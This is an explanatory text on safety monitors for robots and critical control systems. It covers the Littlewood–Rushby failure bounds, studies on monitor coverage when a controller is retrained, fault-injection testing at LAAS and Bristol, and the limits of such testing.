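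The idea came from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main channel had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it was free of faults. The requirement was that it fail no more than once in 1,000 demands (situations in which the reactor must shut down). The second channel was hard-wired and much simpler, and either channel could shut down the reactor.

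Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. They distinguish the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, p_A, from the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, p_B. A p_B of 0.01 means roughly that one in 100 monitors developed and checked with the same rigour for the same problem would contain a dangerous fault, not that a monitor would fail on 1% of demands.

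The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel never fails, so a system failure requires the complex channel to fail and the simple one to be imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect channel fails every time the complex one does. This gives

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

We can multiply the probabilities because whether a program is imperfect does not change from one demand to the next. Knowing that the simple channel contains a fault tells us nothing about whether the complex channel will fail on the next demand.

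Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong because both channels may fail on the same hard demands. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel fails, independently of the other, on a tenth of those and never otherwise. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of one in a million. The true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. The bound avoids this problem by assuming complete dependence whenever the simple channel is imperfect.

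The result holds only if each channel can bring the system to a safe state on its own, the channels share very little, and the stated safety properties are correct. The calculation leaves out random hardware failures, which engineers have to add to it.

If final testing reveals one dangerous failure of the monitor, p_B becomes 1 and the bound is no better than the one for the controller alone. Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. The argument therefore suits a monitor that compares two distances much better than one that contains a neural network.

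### Doubts about the numbers

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and an assessor's doubts about them can be linked. For example, if the controller fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may suspect that the monitor's developers misunderstood it too.

Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a probability C that a common fault makes both channels fail. The bound becomes approximately C + p_A × p_B. With their suggested value of 0.00001 for C, the bound in the example is 0.00002, twice the simple product.

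As p_A and p_B get smaller, the common faults soon dominate the system's failure probability. Random tests that reflect real use can support a p_A of about 0.0001, and Littlewood and Rushby consider the same value credible for p_B after thorough verification. The product would be one in 100 million, but with the same C we could still claim only about one in 100,000 for the system. Littlewood and Rushby also acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing probabilities of imperfection, so a value such as 0.01 is a judgement.

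*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) presents an alternative that multiplies the claims and adds the doubts, without assuming independent beliefs. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be at least 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor has only fairly modest confidence in a very strong claim.

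### From shutdown systems to monitored controllers

A robot's controller works continuously, so its failures have a rate per hour. Littlewood and Rushby extend the bound to this case:

rate of missed failures ≤ M₁ + F_A × p_B

F_A is the controller's failure rate, and M₁ is the rate of failures from anything the controller shares with the monitor. If the warehouse robot's controller fails 0.001 times per hour, 5% of those failures come from shared causes, and p_B is 0.01, then the bound is 0.00005 + 0.00095 × 0.01, or about 0.00006 per hour. Shared causes account for more than four fifths of the bound. The formula covers only whether the monitor raises the alarm, so the engineer still has to add the cases in which the brakes don't prevent the harm.

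Needless interventions need a separate calculation. In a two-channel shutdown system, either channel can trip the reactor without cause, so a second channel makes missed demands rarer but adds its own needless shutdowns. In a monitored system, only the monitor can raise a false alarm:

rate of needless interventions ≤ M₂ + F_B × p_B2

Here p_B2 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that can cause false alarms, F_B is how often it would then raise them, and M₂ is the contribution from shared parts. The controller seldom fails, but the monitor can give a false alarm at any time while it is operating. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that p_B2 may have to be as low as one in a million if a needless intervention is dangerous. If testing shows that F_B is small, about one in 1,000 can be enough.

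In May 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus A300 triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as a sign of a faulty data bus, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

The opposite problem occurred on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. A monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight.

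The A300's monitor did what its designers had specified. A low probability of imperfection therefore provides little protection if the monitor's rule is a poor indicator of the danger. Littlewood and Rushby argue that such a rule can't be "perfect" in their sense because it works better in some situations than in others. Its accuracy has to be measured, as a detection rate does.

### Coverage belongs to the pair

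A measurement of the monitor's coverage may no longer be accurate after the controller changes, even if the new controller is safer.

Suppose a controller has 100 dangerous failures in a test and the monitor catches 90. Training then removes 80 of those 90. The monitor now catches ten of the remaining 20 failures, so its coverage has fallen from 90% to 50%. The controller fails 80% less often, but the robot causes as much harm as before because the ten failures the monitor misses remain.

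Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a neural network to drive a car in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions at successive stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used a simulated lidar and conventional software to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and could trigger emergency braking.

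Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The researchers first ran each trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the same actions with the monitor and let it brake during the last two seconds before a crash. Without this replay, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and kept it from reaching the same danger.

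The second and fifth versions had the lowest crash rates without a monitor. The table compares them, with crashes given per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without the monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes with the monitor, version 2 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
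| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 was safer than version 2 without the monitor but crashed more often with it. In the worst case, with twice as many vehicles, version 5 had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. Version 5 had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining dangerous situations were too hard for the monitor.

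An engineer who applied the coverage measured with version 2 to version 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the traffic levels. This is 39% below the observed rate of 0.174.

The effect is not inevitable. Version 5 with the monitor was still safer than version 1 with the monitor, and the monitor reduced crashes for every version. The car was also extremely unsafe by real-world standards, and the researchers studied only one training sequence. They present the result as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is.

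The experiment also left out the harm false alarms can do, because the monitor could brake only when a crash was imminent. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps. At ten steps per second, a rate of 0.5% means one such step every 20 seconds on average, although they may come in clusters, and a real car that braked each time would be unusable.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part. This removes much of the saving from separating them, unless the safety argument rests on the monitor alone. Such an argument could use the probability that the monitor is imperfect, which doesn't change when the controller is retrained, although the monitor's measured coverage may.

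Coverage can change even when the controller and monitor stay the same. For example, the failure detector that Podolinsky and colleagues tested in 2026 did much worse on new tasks than on familiar ones. A coverage figure should therefore come with the controller and monitor versions and the conditions of use.

### Fault injection

A good controller fails too rarely for engineers to measure fault coverage by waiting for failures. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, collecting 300 would take 300,000 hours. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose, which is called fault injection.

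Testers first choose the faults, preferably from every class that could affect the machine. For a warehouse robot, these might include a frozen planner, a stuck scanner, a wrong map, a corrupted speed command and a wet floor. Testers also need to specify when and in what situation each fault occurs, since a planner that freezes in an empty hall may harm nobody.

They then run each case twice, once without the monitor and once with it. The run without the monitor shows whether the fault would have caused harm. For dangerous faults, both runs normally take place in simulation or with dummies. The two results together determine how to classify the case, as in this invented test of 1,000 faults.

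| Without the monitor | With the monitor | Class | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | The monitor reacts and there is no harm | Caught | 372 |
| Harm | The monitor reacts but there is still harm | Too late or too weak | 16 |
| Harm | The monitor doesn't react | Missed | 12 |
| No harm | The monitor reacts needlessly | False alarm | 43 |
| No harm | The monitor's reaction causes harm | Caused by the monitor | 2 |
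| No harm | The monitor doesn't react | Harmless | 555 |

Of the 1,000 injected faults, 400 caused harm without the monitor. The monitor detected 388 of these (97%), and its reaction worked in 372 of those cases (96%), so fault coverage is 372/400, or 93%. The other 600 faults are excluded because they caused no harm even without the monitor, and counting them as covered would raise the figure to 97%.

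The 93% also depends on the mix of faults tested. Suppose 20 of the 400 harmful faults were stuck scanners, and the monitor missed ten of those. If stuck scanners make up 20% of the dangerous failures in real use, rather than 5% as in the test, coverage falls to about 86%. Engineers should therefore report results for each kind of fault and weight them by how often each occurs in real use.

### Testing request checkers at LAAS

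R2C, the request checker from the Toulouse laboratory LAAS, is part of the software level that checks a robot's decisions before they reach the functional layer. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) explains that this level runs in step with the decisional layer and holds back any decision that could cause a fault.

Powell, Arlat and colleagues, in *Testing the Input Timing Robustness of Real-time Control Software for Autonomous Systems*, tested the same kind of protection in the functional layer itself. Their results are evidence about the principle and the test method, but not about R2C, which they did not test.

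The robot, a rover called Dala that LAAS used for navigation experiments, carried out a simulated planetary mission. Its functional layer had to enforce 21 safety properties. For example, some required a module to finish initialising before starting an activity, and others prevented two activities from running at the same time. The layer could reject a badly timed request or interrupt a running activity.

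The researchers wrote one valid mission script in which the rover drove to set places, took photographs and communicated with an orbiter. They then made 300 faulty scripts from it by randomly deleting, inserting or reordering requests. The software that runs the scripts rejected seven as obviously wrong. The other 293 ran on three versions of the functional layer: GenoM, an established design with only some of the protections, and BIP-A and BIP-B, an early and a later version built with a formal development method. A separate program compared the recorded requests and replies with the 21 properties.

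| Version | Correct reactions when protection was needed | Scripts that hung | Scripts with an apparent miss | Scripts without any problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM | 93.1% | 0 | 74 | 74.1% |
| BIP-A | 96.3% | 42 | 40 | 72.7% |
| BIP-B | 99.7% | 1 | 11 | 95.9% |

GenoM scored 93.1% overall, but it had no protection for two of the four families of properties and reacted correctly to none of those violations. The average was still high because most of the violations in the test belonged to the other two families. BIP-A also scored zero on one family because its developers had accidentally left out a connection in the model, a mistake that the fault injection exposed.

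The remaining script that hung on BIP-B did so because of a defect in the program that translated the formal model into code. The developers had proved properties of the model, but the software on the robot did not match it exactly.

Powell and colleagues examined BIP-B's 11 apparent misses by hand and concluded that all of them were errors in the test. The analysis program recorded requests and replies at the boundary of the functional layer. When two events happened almost together, it could record them in a different order from the one inside the layer, which made a correct reaction look like a miss.

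The same delay can make a real miss look correct, and nobody would investigate it because nothing in the record looks wrong. The true coverage of BIP-B could therefore be higher or lower than 99.7%. For extremely critical systems, the researchers recommend observing the software in more detail.

### The Bristol Safety Protection System

Woodman and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a monitor, the Safety Protection System, with a list of rules called safety policies. When a policy's conditions hold, the monitor slows or stops the relevant motors, regardless of the controller's commands. It can block movement in one direction and allow it in another, so a robot in front of a table can still reverse.

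The test used a simulated mobile robot that sorted good parts from bad ones and sometimes took a part from a person. A hazard analysis led to 22 policies, including "obstruction imminent" and "floor moisture high".

In the first experiment, the researchers injected a command to drive forward while the robot stood at a table. The monitor blocked the command 72 seconds into the task. Without the monitor, the robot would have hit the table.

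The other experiments used an ultrasonic distance sensor. The monitor takes several readings and calculates a confidence level, which falls when the readings are scattered. The researchers injected two false readings 50 milliseconds apart, and in a separate run they made the sensor fail completely. Both times, the confidence level dropped below the required 0.7, which triggers a stop.

They also measured that, over 20 trials, the monitor restricted the motors an average of 218 milliseconds after a person stood in front of the robot. The robot moved at no more than 0.15 m/s, so it could travel about 3 cm in that time. At the warehouse robot's 2 m/s, it would travel 44 cm.

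Woodman and colleagues report no missed cases, but they injected only one bad command, two false readings and one sensor failure. Even if these were a random sample of real faults, four successes out of four would show with 95% confidence only that coverage is above about 47%. The researchers chose the faults, and they say the first result was to be expected because the policy always activates at a table. The experiments show that the mechanism works but don't measure its coverage.

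The tests did not include a sensor that freezes at a plausible distance. Its readings wouldn't vary, so the formula would assign them the highest possible confidence, and the robot could drive into an obstacle while the monitor treated the path as clear. A check for readings that never change would address this.

The 2025 laboratory trials of Safe-ROS leave a similar gap, because nobody can calculate a coverage rate without the number of trials.

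### What the tests cannot show

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a paper on software testing in robotics, adopts a definition of testing as running a finite set of cases selected from a usually infinite range. The selected cases may leave out the ones that matter most for a monitor, because nobody thought of them.

Suppose the warehouse robot's monitor catches 94% of the injected faults, but faults of those kinds account for only 90% of the dangerous failures in real use. If the monitor catches none of the others, its true coverage is about 85%, and the residual rate is about 0.00015 per hour instead of 0.00006. More runs with the same list of faults would make the 94% more precise but would not reveal this error. In practice the 90% is unknown, because it depends on faults that nobody has listed.

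Rare events make coverage hard to measure, even when engineers know about them. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99.9%, engineers must test the monitor on about 3,000 harmful faults without a single miss. Random tests may never produce a dangerous combination, such as a wet floor, a heavy load and a worker who slips. Engineers can inject the combination, but the coverage figure then depends on their estimate of how often it occurs.

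Simulation makes thousands of dangerous runs practical, but the same error can affect every run. Suppose the simulated warehouse robot brakes at 2 m/s², but the real one brakes at only 1.6 m/s² on a dusty floor. Including the allowance for sensor error, the real robot needs 1.95 m to stop from 2 m/s, rather than the simulated 1.70 m. If every injected obstacle appears 1.8 m ahead, the monitor prevents every collision in simulation even though the real robot would hit every obstacle.

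Simulated sensors may be simplified too. Terrosi and colleagues modified their simulated lidar because a realistic one required too much computation. Powell and colleagues recommend also testing the real robot, without injected faults, to reveal timing problems and sensor inaccuracies that are hard to simulate. Engineers testing a monitor can also repeat some of the injected faults on the real machine, at low speed or with a dummy in place of a person, and compare the stopping distances with the simulated ones.

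Engineers can use records from real use to correct the list of faults. If the monitor often intervenes for a reason that the tests did not include, they should add it to the list and recalculate the coverage. However, these records are biased toward failures that the monitor detected, because a missed failure may leave no trace until someone is hurt. Engineers therefore also need an independent record, such as a separate camera that captures near misses.
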